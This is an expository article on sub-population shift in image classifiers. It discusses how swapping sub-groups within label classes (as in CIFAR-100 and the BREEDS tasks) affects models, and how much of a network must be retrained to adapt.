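# Sub-population shifts within label classes, and how much of a trained model must change to meet them

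## Label classes, sub-groups and the ways data can shift

Sub-population shift is a change in the kinds of examples that make up a category while the category stays the same. It is one of several ways a classifier, a program that assigns labels to inputs, can receive data unlike its training data.

In the image dataset CIFAR-100, for example, the label "vehicles 1" covers bicycles, motorcycles, pick-up trucks, buses and trains. Suppose a classifier learns this label from bicycles and motorcycles only, and is then given pictures of pick-up trucks, buses and trains. The correct label is still "vehicles 1", but the pictures look different. A bus has a boxy outline and no handlebars or open frame. A classifier that did well on two-wheelers may fail on buses, and whoever maintains it has to decide how much of it to retrain.

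In *Seq-to-Final*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2024) built this case into a benchmark for models that must keep up with data that change over time. They claimed that such a swap requires a larger change to the model than a shift that affects every image in the same way, such as a red tint.

The *label class* is the category the model has to predict, here "vehicles 1". Buses are a *sub-group* within that class. A sub-group is called a *sub-class* if the dataset names it, as CIFAR-100 does with buses. The *source* is the data distribution the model was trained on, and the *target* is the distribution it must now work on.

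### CIFAR-100

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew CIFAR-100 from a much larger collection of tiny images. Krizhevsky describes its layout in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers per image. The dataset has 100 fine classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. Each fine class has 600 images, 500 for training and 100 for testing. Every image has a fine label, such as "bus", and a coarse label for its superclass, such as "vehicles 1".

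The dataset is useful for studying sub-group swaps because each image has both a coarse and a fine label. An experimenter trains the model on the coarse labels and uses the fine labels, which the model never receives, to assign images to the source or the target.

The superclasses group classes by convenience as much as by appearance. Krizhevsky concedes that mushrooms are not really fruit or vegetables, though they share a superclass with apples and pears. The vehicle superclasses are more awkward, because trains are in "vehicles 1" with bicycles, while streetcars are in "vehicles 2" with lawn-mowers, rockets, tanks and tractors. A model that has learned "vehicles 1" from two-wheelers and "vehicles 2" from streetcars may well put a train in the wrong class. A swap can therefore bring in pictures that are not only unfamiliar but also similar to those of another label.

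### Features and the output layer

The image classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each transform the numbers they get from the layer below. The inputs to the last layer are called *features*. ResNet-18, a standard design and the largest network that Ji and colleagues used, turns the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR picture into 512 features.

The *output layer* turns features into scores by weighted sums. Write z for the list of features. The score for label c is then

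s_c = w_c · z + b_c,

where w_c is a list of weights, one for each feature, and b_c is a constant. The label with the highest score is the prediction. With 512 features and 20 labels the output layer has 20 × 512 = 10,240 weights and 20 constants, about a thousandth of the network's 11 million or so adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, call the output layer the "head" and everything beneath it the "feature extractor".

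If the layers below the output layer produce identical features for two pictures, the pictures get identical scores, whatever the output layer's weights. Retraining only the output layer therefore cannot restore a distinction that the layers below have removed.

Training sets the parameters by reducing a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. For classifiers, the usual loss converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one and takes the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. This loss is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the training loss, which is the average loss over the training examples. The procedure uses only those examples, so a network can reach a very low loss on bicycles and motorcycles with features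 that are useless for recognising a train.

### Ways of adapting a trained model

The studies discussed here adapt a model that has already learned the source well, using a modest number of labelled examples from the target. In a typical case from *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the source has 50,000 ordinary training images and the target has 1,000 corrupted ones. The studies then measure accuracy on target images that the model has not trained on. The choice of method is interesting because target data are scarce. If they were plentiful, one could simply train on them.

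*Linear probing*, the option that takes the least computation, trains the output layer on the target examples and freezes the rest of the network. The features stay the same, and only their weighting changes. How well this works depends on the quality of the features, which has improved a great deal. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 96.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 from linear probing on the frozen features of a network with seven billion parameters. The networks in the 2024 benchmark had roughly one million to eleven million parameters and started from random values, so their results may not carry over to current models. However, the output layer in the DINOv3 test was trained on examples of every class, which makes its task easier than classifying a bus without having trained on any.

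*Full fine-tuning* continues to train every layer on the target examples. Unlike linear probing, it can build new features. It can also overfit, which means fitting the peculiarities of a small target sample and losing useful things the network had learned from the source.

A compromise, *linear probing followed by full fine-tuning*, trains the output layer first and then trains the other layers with it. Kumar and colleagues argue that when fine-tuning starts with random output weights, the lower layers immediately begin changing to compensate for the output layer's errors. Their features change for the kinds of input in the training examples and much less for other kinds, so the two sets of features become inconsistent. If the output layer is already good, the lower layers change less. This argument has less force in the vehicle example than in the setting Kumar and colleagues considered,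 because the old output layer already has weights for "vehicles 1" and fine-tuning can start from those.

Lee and colleagues added the option of training one block of neighbouring layers, at any depth, and freezing the others, which they call *surgical fine-tuning*. They write the network as a chain of functions, f = fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₁, where f₁ takes in the pixels and fₙ is the output layer, and minimise the target loss over only the parameters in a chosen set S of layers. Linear probing sets S = {n}, and full fine-tuning includes every layer in S. Choices such as S = {1}, which retrains only the layer nearest the pixels, are unusual. Earlier practice was mostly to freeze the early layers and retrain the later ones, on the view that early layers hold general-purpose features worth keeping.

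Engineers now often adapt large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and adds to each a small trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices. Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, apply LoRA to models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Engineers usually give every layer of these models a correction of the same rank. Syed and colleagues object that this presumes every part of the network needs equal adjustment. Lee and colleagues had raised much the same objection to routine fine-tuning four years earlier.

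### Input-level, output-level and intermediate shifts

Lee and colleagues sorted shifts by the level at which the data change, and Ji and colleagues took over the scheme with small alterations.

An *input-level* shift changes the images but not their labels. Ji and colleagues created three: faint noise, which adds a random whole number between −3 and +2 to each colour value; a rotation of every image by 30 degrees; and a red tint, which adds 30 to the red value of every pixel. These are *global shifts* because each applies the same rule to every image, whatever its label.

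An *output-level* shift changes what the labels mean but not the images. Both groups used a version on the ten-class sister dataset CIFAR-10 in which label y becomes 9 − y, so aeroplanes and trucks, for example, swap labels. A network can adapt perfectly to this shift by reordering the rows of weights in its output layer.

Lee and colleagues call the kind of shift between these *feature-level*, and Ji and colleagues call it *intermediate-level*. For Lee and colleagues, this category consists of sub-group swaps. In one of their datasets, the label "vegetables" covers some kinds of vegetable in the source and other kinds in the target. Ji and colleagues added a shift that has no sub-groups, in which images with some labels are rotated 30 degrees clockwise and the rest 30 degrees counterclockwise. Both shifts belong in the category because the change to an image depends on its label.

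Lee and colleagues expected the level to matter because each kind of shift changes one thing and keeps the rest. A labelled picture can be thought of as made in steps. Someone names a category, a particular kind of object stands in for it, and a camera records the object under some light. A classifier works through these steps in reverse, from pixels back to the name. If only the camera has changed, the repair should belong near the pixels, and if only the naming has changed, near the output. Swapping bicycles for buses changes the middle step, so the repair should belong in the middle layers. This is an intuition, and a real network may not store the steps in separate layers, but others have found it useful. In *GeneralizeFormer*, Ambekar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) organised their tests of a later adaptation method around the same three levels.

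Ji and colleagues also describe the classes of shift in terms of probability. They treat input-level shifts as changes in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, and intermediate shifts as changes in the conditional distribution P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs among examples with label Y. Taken literally, this does not separate the two, since a red tint also changes P(X|Y) by changing the distribution of vehicle pictures. They differ because one rule describes the tint for every label, whereas we can't infer from a swap of bicycles for buses what has happened to the mammals.

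Another weakness of the scheme appears in how Lee and colleagues classify a shift on CelebA, a set of photographs of faces. The task is to predict hair colour, which is correlated with gender in the source data, while in the target data all four combinations of the two are equally common. Only the proportions of sub-groups within each label class have changed. This is a sub-population shift by the ordinary definition and by a common current one; *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) uses the term for changes in sub-group proportions between training and test data. Lee and colleagues nevertheless count it as an output-level shift, presumably because the source already contained every sub-group, so the model has the features for each and only their weighting is wrong. If so, the classification rests partly on a guess about which layer will need repair, and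 some caution is warranted in treating it as independent evidence when that layer turns out to be the right one.

From here on, "sub-population shift" covers both new proportions of existing sub-groups and new sub-groups. The vehicle example is the harder case, in which the source data has no examples of the new sub-groups.

### The claim that label-dependent shifts need larger changes

Ji and colleagues, citing Lee and colleagues, write that changing the layers near the input is usually enough to address input-level shifts, and that changing the output layer alone is usually enough for output-level shifts. They write that addressing the intermediate shifts, the sub-group swap and the label-dependent rotation, "requires larger changes in the model", but they give no citation for this claim and no measurement of the size of the change alongside it. In an appendix, they repeat that intermediate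 shifts are harder to address, while a label flip is relatively easy because only the output layer needs retraining.

Lee and colleagues held that each kind of shift, including sub-group swaps, calls for changing only a small part of what the network has learned. In their experiments, fine-tuning a single middle block was enough to beat fine-tuning the whole network on such swaps. On that view, a swap needs a change in a different part of the network than a tint does. Their paper is the obvious source for the claim that a swap also needs a larger change, but it does not quite support that claim.

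Much depends on what "larger" means. It could refer to the number of layers that have to change, or to the distance that the parameters travel. Syed and colleagues measure the distance for one region of a network at a time, as

ρ = ‖θ_after − θ_before‖ / ‖θ_before‖,

where θ stands for the region's parameters before and after training with all other regions frozen. They treat ρ as a stand-in for how much adaptation a region needs, and warn that it also depends on how the training is run. A reader with a practical bent might prefer to count the target examples needed, or to look at the accuracy still missing, after adaptation, in comparison with an *oracle*, a model trained on plentiful data from the target alone.

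These measures can rank the same changes differently. Reversing the ten labels of CIFAR-10 rearranges the whole output layer, which is a large change by the measure ρ, but it affects only that layer and leaves the features unchanged. Full fine-tuning might shift all 11 million parameters of a ResNet-18 very slightly. Which change is larger depends on the measure, and Ji and colleagues did not pick one. The later sections test their claim on several measures.

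## How a change of sub-groups alters the conditional distribution

Before asking how much of a model has to change, one needs an exact account of what a swap of sub-groups does to the data. Some pictures with the label "vehicles 1" show bicycles, some show buses, and so on. The distribution of pictures under that label is therefore a weighted average of the distributions for its sub-groups, which statisticians call a *mixture*:

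P(X | Y = y) = Σₖ w(k | y) · P(X | y, k).

Here k runs over the sub-groups of label y, w(k | y) is the share of the label's examples that belong to sub-group k, and P(X | y, k) is the distribution of pictures within that sub-group. The shares under each label add up to one. A sub-population shift changes the shares but not the distributions within sub-groups. For example, buses may make up a larger or smaller share of their label after the shift, but they look the same as before.

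The formula covers one label at a time, so it leaves out how common each label is. In practice, a label's frequency and its mix of sub-groups often change together. For example, a city that buys buses ends up with more vehicles as well as a different mix of them. Ji and colleagues kept P(Y) fixed by giving every label the same number of examples, so only the mix within each label changed.

### Changed, added and replaced sub-groups

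Existing sub-groups can change their proportions, a new sub-group can join them (its share rises from zero), or a new sub-group can replace an old one, whose share falls to zero. The table gives an invented example of each. In all three, the same unaltered model correctly labels 95% of bicycles, 60% of motorcycles and 20% of buses. The "fraction moved" is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares.

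| Change | Source shares (bicycles / motorcycles / buses) | Target shares | Fraction moved | Accuracy on the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed proportions | 90% / 10% / 0 | 50% / 50% / 0 | 40% | 91.5% → 77.5% |
| Added sub-group | 50% / 50% / 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 33% | 77.5% → 58.3% |
| Replaced sub-group | 50% / 50% / 0 | 0 / 50% / 50% | 50% | 77.5% → 40.0% |

Accuracy on a label is the average of the model's accuracies on the label's sub-groups, weighted by each sub-group's share of the label. When those shares change, accuracy on the label can fall steeply even if the model does as well on each kind of vehicle as before.

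The ratio of a sub-group's target share to its source share matters more than the fraction moved, by which adding buses is the smallest change in the table. When the proportions change, the ratio is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for bicycles and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for motorcycles. *Importance weighting* can then imitate the target by multiplying the training loss on each example by the ratio for its sub-group. For buses, the ratio has a zero in the denominator because the source has no bus pictures, and no weight can make up for their absence.

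Even where the weights exist, they may have little effect on the trained model. *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025), a doctoral thesis on how networks learn features, studies linear models with more parameters than training examples. Such a model can fit every example exactly, and from a given starting point gradient descent can reach only one exact fit. Zhai proved that, under mild conditions, training therefore ends at the same parameters whatever positive weights the examples carry. In a demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, five of a 0 and one of a 1, ordinary training, importance weighting and a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group all converged on the same model. They produced different models only when Zhai added a penalty on large parameters that was strong enough to keep the training loss above zero. So a change of proportions can also be hard to handle, but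 the training data at least contain what the model needs to learn.

Ji and colleagues define a sub-population shift as one that introduces a new type within a label class or replaces one type with another. This definition does not cover the first row of the table.

### Covariate shift or conditional shift

Researchers disagree about what to call these changes. Ji and colleagues call them *conditional shifts* because P(X|Y) changes. Zhai classifies changes of sub-groups as *covariate shift* (a covariate is an input variable), assuming that the true rule from input to label stays fixed and only the distribution of inputs changes.

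The two names refer to different conditional distributions, and both can be right at once. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a picture x has label y is

P(y | x) = P(y) Σₖ w(k | y) P(x | y, k) / Σ_y′ P(y′) Σₖ w(k | y′) P(x | y′, k).

Let x be a clear picture of a bus. Only the bus sub-group can produce it, so all the terms but one are zero. That term is both the numerator and the denominator, so the probability of "vehicles 1" given x is 1. If buses go from a tenth of the label to half of it, P(X|Y) changes, but the term grows fivefold in both places and P(Y|X) is still 1.

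A change of sub-groups leaves P(Y|X) the same for a clear picture, but can change it for an ambiguous one. At 32 by 32 pixels, some pictures could as easily show a bus as a streetcar, and CIFAR-100 puts buses in "vehicles 1" and streetcars in "vehicles 2". If the source has streetcars but no buses, such a picture certainly belongs to "vehicles 2". Once buses are as common as streetcars, it is equally likely to have either label. P(Y|X) has then changed for that picture, so strictly speaking the shift is no longer a covariate shift.

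People who work with photographs can usually ignore ambiguous images, but in medicine the inputs seldom determine the label. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) considers patients described by demographic features, such as age and sex, and by symptoms of a disease. It concludes that when the demographic mix changes, neither covariate shift (P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays fixed) nor *label shift* (P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays fixed) necessarily holds. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022) shows that when the frequencies of a hidden sub-group have changed, a correction based on either assumption leaves an error that more data does not remove.

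The distinction between covariate shift and conditional shift is also sharper for tabular data than for photographs. *TAFFY* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, generates the two shifts separately. For a covariate shift, it picks a point in the input space and gives more weight to rows near it, whatever their label, which preserves P(Y|X). For a conditional shift, it picks a separate point for each class and rescales the weights within the class to keep the class proportions fixed. If rows with the same inputs can have different labels, weights that depend on the label generally change P(Y|X), so the conditional shift is not a covariate shift. The two terms describe the same shift only when the input determines the label.

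Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the source distribution does not determine P(Y|X) at inputs to which it gives zero probability. When buses are a new sub-group, the claim that P(Y|X) is "unchanged" for them therefore rests on outside knowledge, namely that people would have called a bus "vehicles 1" all along. This is not in doubt for CIFAR-100, whose makers fixed the hierarchy in advance, but a learner that has only the source data could just as well put buses with the streetcars. Chen and Xia propose a measure that remains defined in such cases. It pairs source inputs with target inputs, mostly nearby ones, by finding a way to turn one distribution into the other with little total movement, and then compares the labels within each pair.

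### When a feature stops meaning what it meant

So far X has stood for the whole picture, but the output layer takes features as its input. The conditional distribution of the label given the features can change even if the distribution given the picture stays fixed.

Suppose that 80% of buses and 80% of streetcars look boxy, and that no other vehicle does. Let "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2" be equally common, and let streetcars make up a third of "vehicles 2" throughout. The source has no buses. A boxy vehicle in the source is then always a streetcar, and a boxy shape never means "vehicles 1". Now let buses become a third of "vehicles 1". The share of boxy pictures under that label rises from zero to 1/3 × 0.8, or about 27%, which is exactly the share under "vehicles 2". Hence

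P(vehicles 1 | boxy) = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.27) = 1/2,

where it used to be zero. The correct label of every picture is what it always was, but the rule from "boxy" to a label has changed completely.

The absence of a boxy shape also stops being informative. In the source, 58% of the vehicles that are not boxy belong to "vehicles 1", and in the target 50% do. In the source, the best rule for a model with only this feature is to predict "vehicles 2" for boxy shapes and "vehicles 1" for everything else, which is right 63% of the time. In the target, the same rule is right half the time and gets four buses in five wrong. No other rule based on this feature does better there, because boxy shapes are now equally common under both labels, so new output weights would not help. The model would need a feature that tells a bus from a streetcar, such as one that responds to tyres or rails, and nothing in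 this source would have led it to learn one. This example is a worst case, because a real network has hundreds of features and some may happen to distinguish the two.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, gave the general form of this argument. (Sontag is also an author of the 2024 benchmark.) Let φ be the function that turns a picture x into features z. Then the target's rule from features to labels is

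p_target(y | z) = ∫ p(y | x) p_target(x) dx / ∫ p_target(x) dx,

where both integrals run over all the pictures x with φ(x) = z. The formula takes every picture that the features fail to tell apart and averages the correct labels, weighting each picture by how common it is in the target. The rule p(y | x) inside the integral is fixed. The weights are not, so the average can change. With "boxy" for z, the average runs over streetcars alone in the source and over streetcars and buses in equal numbers in the target.

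The same paper gives a small example of how severe this problem can be. Points lie in a square centred on zero, and the correct label is 1 if the vertical coordinate is positive. The source has points only in the upper left and lower right quarters, and the target has points only in the other two. In the source, the coordinates always have opposite signs, so a model that uses only the horizontal coordinate can label every point correctly, and so can a model that uses only the vertical one. In the target, the horizontal model labels every point incorrectly, while the vertical model is still always correct. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in source and target. Labelled source points and unlabelled target points are therefore not enough to tell which model will work on the target.

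Johansson and colleagues write that the rule from features to labels is guaranteed to hold under every change of distribution only if φ is invertible, meaning that the picture can be recovered from its features. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) relaxes this condition and requires only that the features be *sufficient*, which roughly means that they keep everything in the picture that bears on its label. This is a more reasonable requirement for a classifier, but a network trained only on the source can easily fail to meet it, because features that determine the label of every source picture may leave out what is needed to label a bus.

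The same paper notes that insufficient features can still survive some shifts. Replacing bicycles with pick-up trucks, which are never boxy in this example, leaves the rule for boxy shapes unchanged. The damage from a swap therefore depends on whether the new sub-group shares feature values with another label, and cannot be determined from the size of the change in P(X|Y) alone.

### Label reversals and tints

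On its own, the mixture formula is not a satisfactory definition of sub-population shift, because it would count reversing the CIFAR-10 labels as replacing every sub-group. The reversal leaves P(Y) unchanged, as Ji and colleagues note, because all the labels are equally common, but it changes P(X|Y) completely. Label 0, for example, now contains trucks instead of aeroplanes, so the share of aeroplanes under it falls from one to zero and the share of trucks rises from zero to one.

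A condition that both sides of the naming dispute would recognise can exclude the reversal. In a sub-population shift, the shares of the sub-groups change within the labels, and every picture keeps its correct label. Reversing the labels violates the second requirement.

A red tint satisfies this condition, since a reddish bus is still a bus. The tint changes P(X|Y) by altering the distributions within the sub-groups, P(X | y, k), while leaving the sub-groups' shares unchanged. This distinction is slightly fragile because it depends on how one draws the sub-groups. One could define "red-tinted buses" as a separate sub-group whose share has risen from zero to one.

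A better reason to keep tints separate is that a single correction can undo a tint but not a swap of sub-groups. A red tint is an example of what Storkey (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, called a *domain shift*, a change in the system of measurement. The observed input x is a function f of an unobserved x₀, and only f differs between training and use. Storkey's example is a camera that moves from a well-lit to a badly lit place, where a single correction of pixel brightness can make up for much of the difference. For a red tint, subtracting the added red undoes the shift for every label and every sub-group, including any defined later.

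The change in P(X|Y) does not seem to explain why sub-group swaps are difficult, since label reversals and tints change it too. The amount of change does not track the difficulty either. A reversal replaces all the inputs under every label, yet the model needs only new output weights. Ji and colleagues' pixel-based measure of the change in P(X|Y) was higher for red tints than for sub-group swaps, though they concede that it may not capture which shifts are harder to learn.

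In *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) treated swapped CIFAR-10 labels as a distribution shift and retrained only the output weights on the new data. Even with plenty of new data, accuracy still depended on how they had trained the layers below. Good features evidently help when only the labels change, but in that case the old features could be enough. If a change of sub-groups brings buses into a class, the network may need features that it does not have.

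### Older and current names

The mixture formula descends directly from *source component shift*, which Storkey described in the same chapter. ("Source" here means one of several contributing sub-populations, not the training distribution.) Storkey thought it might be the most common form of dataset shift and gave everyday examples, such as a product that comes from several factories in proportions that vary with the retailer's supply chain. In *mixture component shift*, the variant closest to the vehicle example, each example comes from an unrecorded component s. The distribution P(y, x | s) stays the same, and only the proportions P(s) change between training and use. Storkey described this as an extension of a change in label frequencies, with a hidden variable in place of the label.

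Storkey added that the easier it is to tell the components apart, the less one needs to model the shift. If components do not overlap in x, each x comes from only one of them, so a change in their proportions does not alter the correct prediction at that x. The same reasoning supports the name "covariate shift", and it holds for clear pictures. But components that are separate as pictures can overlap as features, as the bus and the streetcar show. Storkey's point also helps little when a component was missing from the training data, because the model had no chance to learn the right label for it.

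In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected published definitions of covariate shift and found that some required P(Y|X) to stay fixed while another required it to change. They proposed naming shifts by the direction of causation. If the inputs cause the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, a change in P(X) with P(Y|X) fixed is covariate shift. If the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, the term "covariate shift" does not apply, and a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed is *concept shift*.

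Under this scheme, the name for the bicycle-and-bus swap depends on how we assume the labels were produced. If an annotator looks at each picture and writes down a label, the picture comes first and the swap is a covariate shift. If someone picks a category, then an object, and then photographs it, the label comes first and the same swap is a concept shift. When a city buys buses, P(X|Y) and P(Y) both change, a case that Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside partly because they considered it impossible to solve at the time.

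The main disagreement in more recent work is whether "subpopulation shift" includes new sub-groups. *WILDS* (2020), a widely used collection of datasets with natural shifts, restricts the term to cases where every group in the test data also occurs in training and only the proportions differ. If the test groups are all new, as when a model trained on images from some hospitals has to work at another, *WILDS* calls the problem *domain generalization*. Zhai makes nearly the same distinction, and under that usage a swap that introduces buses is not a subpopulation shift.

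Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) also use the narrow sense in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*. They write the training and test distributions as mixtures of the same K groups with different weights. In their simulation, two groups each make up 45% of the training data and two others each make up 5%, while all four are equally common in the test data, at 25% each. They tested TabPFN, a pretrained network that labels a new row of a table by comparing it with labelled rows. With training data this lopsided, its accuracy averaged about 66% over the groups and was about 31% on the worst one.

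Kim and colleagues' remedy shows why the difference in usage matters. They trained only 8,320 parameters, 0.016% of the network, and left its features unchanged. The new parameters change how strongly each labelled row counts in the comparison. For a typical test row from a minority group, the weight on labelled rows from its own group rose from 0.23 to 0.56, and accuracy on the worst groups improved. This works because the labelled data already contain some minority rows. If those groups had been absent, as buses are from the source, there would have been no such rows to weight more heavily. The success of a small repair for "subpopulation shift" in the narrow sense is therefore weak evidence that one would suffice for a swap.

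Zhai argues that the narrow sense is enough for today's large pretrained models, because their training sets are so big that an entirely new kind of input is unlikely, and because people usually fine-tune them before using them in a new domain. This argument has some merit, since a network trained on much of the web's imagery has certainly had buses in its data. But those pictures may not have had the label "vehicles 1". If the output layer learned that label from two-wheelers alone, the network can still put buses with streetcars, even if it has excellent features for buses.

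## Building sub-population shifts from label hierarchies

To study a swap of sub-groups, an experimenter must know which sub-group each picture belongs to, and most datasets record only the label that the model has to predict. One could pay people to annotate the sub-groups. It is cheaper to take a dataset whose labels are already detailed, such as "bicycle" and "bus", and treat those labels as the sub-groups of something broader. The construction has four steps:

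1. Take a dataset with fine labels and pool similar fine classes into superclasses.
2. Divide the fine classes of each superclass into two sets with no member in common. Give one set to the source and the other to the target.
3. Train the model on pictures of the source sub-classes, with the superclass as the only label.
4. Measure accuracy on new pictures of the source sub-classes, and again on pictures of the target sub-classes.

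The difference between the two accuracies is the drop in accuracy caused by the shift. The source pictures in step 4 must be new to the model, because otherwise the difference would also include the ordinary gap between training and test performance.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, tried this on CIFAR-100 under the name "subtype robustness". They held out one, two, three or four of the five sub-classes in each superclass, trained classifiers on the rest and tested them on the ones held out. The classifiers were wrong 59.7% of the time, averaged over the four settings. Random guessing among the 20 superclass labels would be wrong 95% of the time, so some of what they learned carried over to the new sub-classes.

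They also built a version from ImageNet-22K, which has photographs in roughly 22,000 categories. They picked 25 broad types by hand and assigned a sub-class to the source if it also belonged to ImageNet-1K, the thousand-class subset on which most image networks of the time were trained. All other sub-classes went to the target. In the revised paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), they retrained only the output layer of networks already trained on ImageNet-1K. Hendrycks and Dietterich thought the gap between source and target should have been far smaller than it was, given millions of training images and only 25 labels.

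### The BREEDS tasks

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) turned the idea into a set of standard tasks. The name comes from the paper's opening example, a model that learns "dog" from poodles and terriers and then has to recognise Dalmatians. The tasks are built from ImageNet-1K, whose classes have places in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. WordNet already supplies candidate superclasses for step 1.

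WordNet's hierarchy was not suitable because it organizes words by meaning, while a classifier works from appearances. Some of its groups are abstract. For example, an umbrella and a roof are both "coverings", though they look nothing alike. Nodes at the same depth can also differ greatly in breadth, and the branch under "dog" is 25 times larger than the one under "cat". Finally, a word can have several parents, which produces overlapping superclasses. Other researchers had earlier formed superclasses by clustering WordNet automatically, and their groups have all three faults. "Organism" included the whole animal kingdom while "produce" was far narrower, and "covering" and "commodity" had 49 ImageNet classes in common.

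Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited the hierarchy by hand. They deleted nodes unrelated to appearance, such as "covering", and attached their children elsewhere. They merged unnecessary levels and inserted dummy levels so that nodes of similar breadth, such as "dog", "cat" and "flower", were at the same depth. They also removed ImageNet classes that did not fit anywhere in the hierarchy. Every node in the resulting tree has one parent.

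The rest of the procedure is automatic. One chooses a depth, takes every node at that depth as a superclass, samples the same number of ImageNet classes from beneath each, and randomly splits each sample into equal halves for source and target. Superclasses with too few classes are excluded. Santurkar and colleagues made four tasks this way. The table gives the size of each task and the accuracy of ResNet-50, a deeper version of the ResNet-18 described earlier, after training from random starting values on the source alone.

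| Task | Superclasses | Sub-classes per superclass (source + target) | Accuracy on source | Accuracy on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 10 + 10 | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 4 + 4 | 89.3% | 51.2% |
| Living-17 | 17 | 2 + 2 | 92.4% | 58.2% |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 2 + 2 | 88.1% | 41.8% |

In Living-17, for example, "bear" means sloth bears and American black bears in the source, and polar bears and brown bears in the target. In Non-living-26, "bus" means trolleybuses and minibuses in the source, and school buses and recreational vehicles in the target.

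ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 29 to 46 points on the target sub-populations. Santurkar and colleagues tested six network designs and report accuracy drops of more than 30% in most cases. Random guessing would score between 3% and 8% on these tasks, so the networks kept much of what they had learned. Designs that were more accurate on the source tended to keep a larger fraction of that accuracy on the target. Retraining the output layer on target images recovered part of the loss.

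A task with narrow superclasses has a milder shift because its sub-classes resemble each other more, but it also has more labels for the model to confuse and fewer training pictures for each. The drops therefore don't rank the four tasks by size of shift.

Santurkar and colleagues also tried several existing training methods meant to protect networks against corrupted images, such as adding random noise to the training pictures or blanking out random patches. None raised the fraction of accuracy kept by more than a few percentage points, and some lowered accuracy on the target. ResNet-18 scored 58.2% on the Living-17 target after ordinary training, 46.2% after training with random noise, and 44.0% after training on pictures repainted to discourage reliance on texture. Protecting a model against disturbances that affect every picture alike evidently does little to help it recognize new subtypes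 of a class, such as a new kind of bear.

### Easier and harder splits

How severe a shift a random split produces depends on which sub-classes land in the source and which in the target. Santurkar and colleagues tested this by making two more versions of their tasks: an easier one, where source and target sub-classes share a common parent lower in the tree, and a harder one, where they are as far apart in the tree as the superclass allows. Source accuracy was about the same in every version, but target accuracy varied considerably and was lowest for the harder split.

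The published class lists show that randomly dividing sub-classes between source and target can produce very different shifts from one label to another. Under "mammal" in Entity-13, dogs make up three of the ten source sub-classes and six of the ten target sub-classes. Learning to label Samoyeds and Irish wolfhounds as mammals helps a model label beagles correctly. The split would be harder if all the dogs were in the source or all were in the target. Under "carnivore" in Entity-30, the source has three dogs and a ferret and the target has four dogs, so the shift is mostly a change of dog breed. Under "fruit" in the same task, the source has strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and apples, while the target has buckeyes, acorns, corn and "ear" (the seed head of a cereal).

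The size of the shift therefore depends partly on how the experimenter, or a random draw, splits the sub-groups between training and test data. A finding that swapping sub-groups lowers accuracy by 30 points applies to a particular split.

### The test with human annotators

The construction does not guarantee that a superclass can be learned from half its members. If people shown strawberries and pineapples could not tell that an acorn belongs in the same group, a model's failure to do so would mean little. Santurkar and colleagues checked whether people can make such generalizations by testing paid annotators on a crowdsourcing site.

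Each annotator saw two groups of 20 source pictures, each from a different superclass, without the superclass names. The annotator then sorted 12 new pictures into the two groups. The new pictures came from the target in the main test and from the source in a control. Santurkar and colleagues paired each superclass with three others chosen at random and gave each task to three annotators. For comparison, they repeated the test with the superclasses from the automatic clustering of WordNet.

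Annotators were only slightly less accurate on target pictures than on source pictures, and in Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. Annotators also did better on all four tasks than on the WordNet equivalents, which supports the manual repairs. For comparison, Santurkar and colleagues had the best network, DenseNet-121, choose between two superclasses at a time. It was more accurate than the annotators on source pictures but less accurate on target pictures.

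This comparison favors the annotators. Santurkar and colleagues withheld the names so that annotators would judge by the pictures alone. But an adult who sees 20 photographs of sloth bears and black bears will think "bears" without being told, and will have seen polar bears before. The network started from random values and learned about animals only from the source pictures. The test shows that a viewer with ordinary visual experience can do the tasks, but it is weaker evidence that the source pictures contain enough information for a learner that has nothing else.

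### Splits of CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 already has superclasses, so researchers have only had to decide how to divide the five sub-classes in each. They have divided them in quite different ways, for different purposes.

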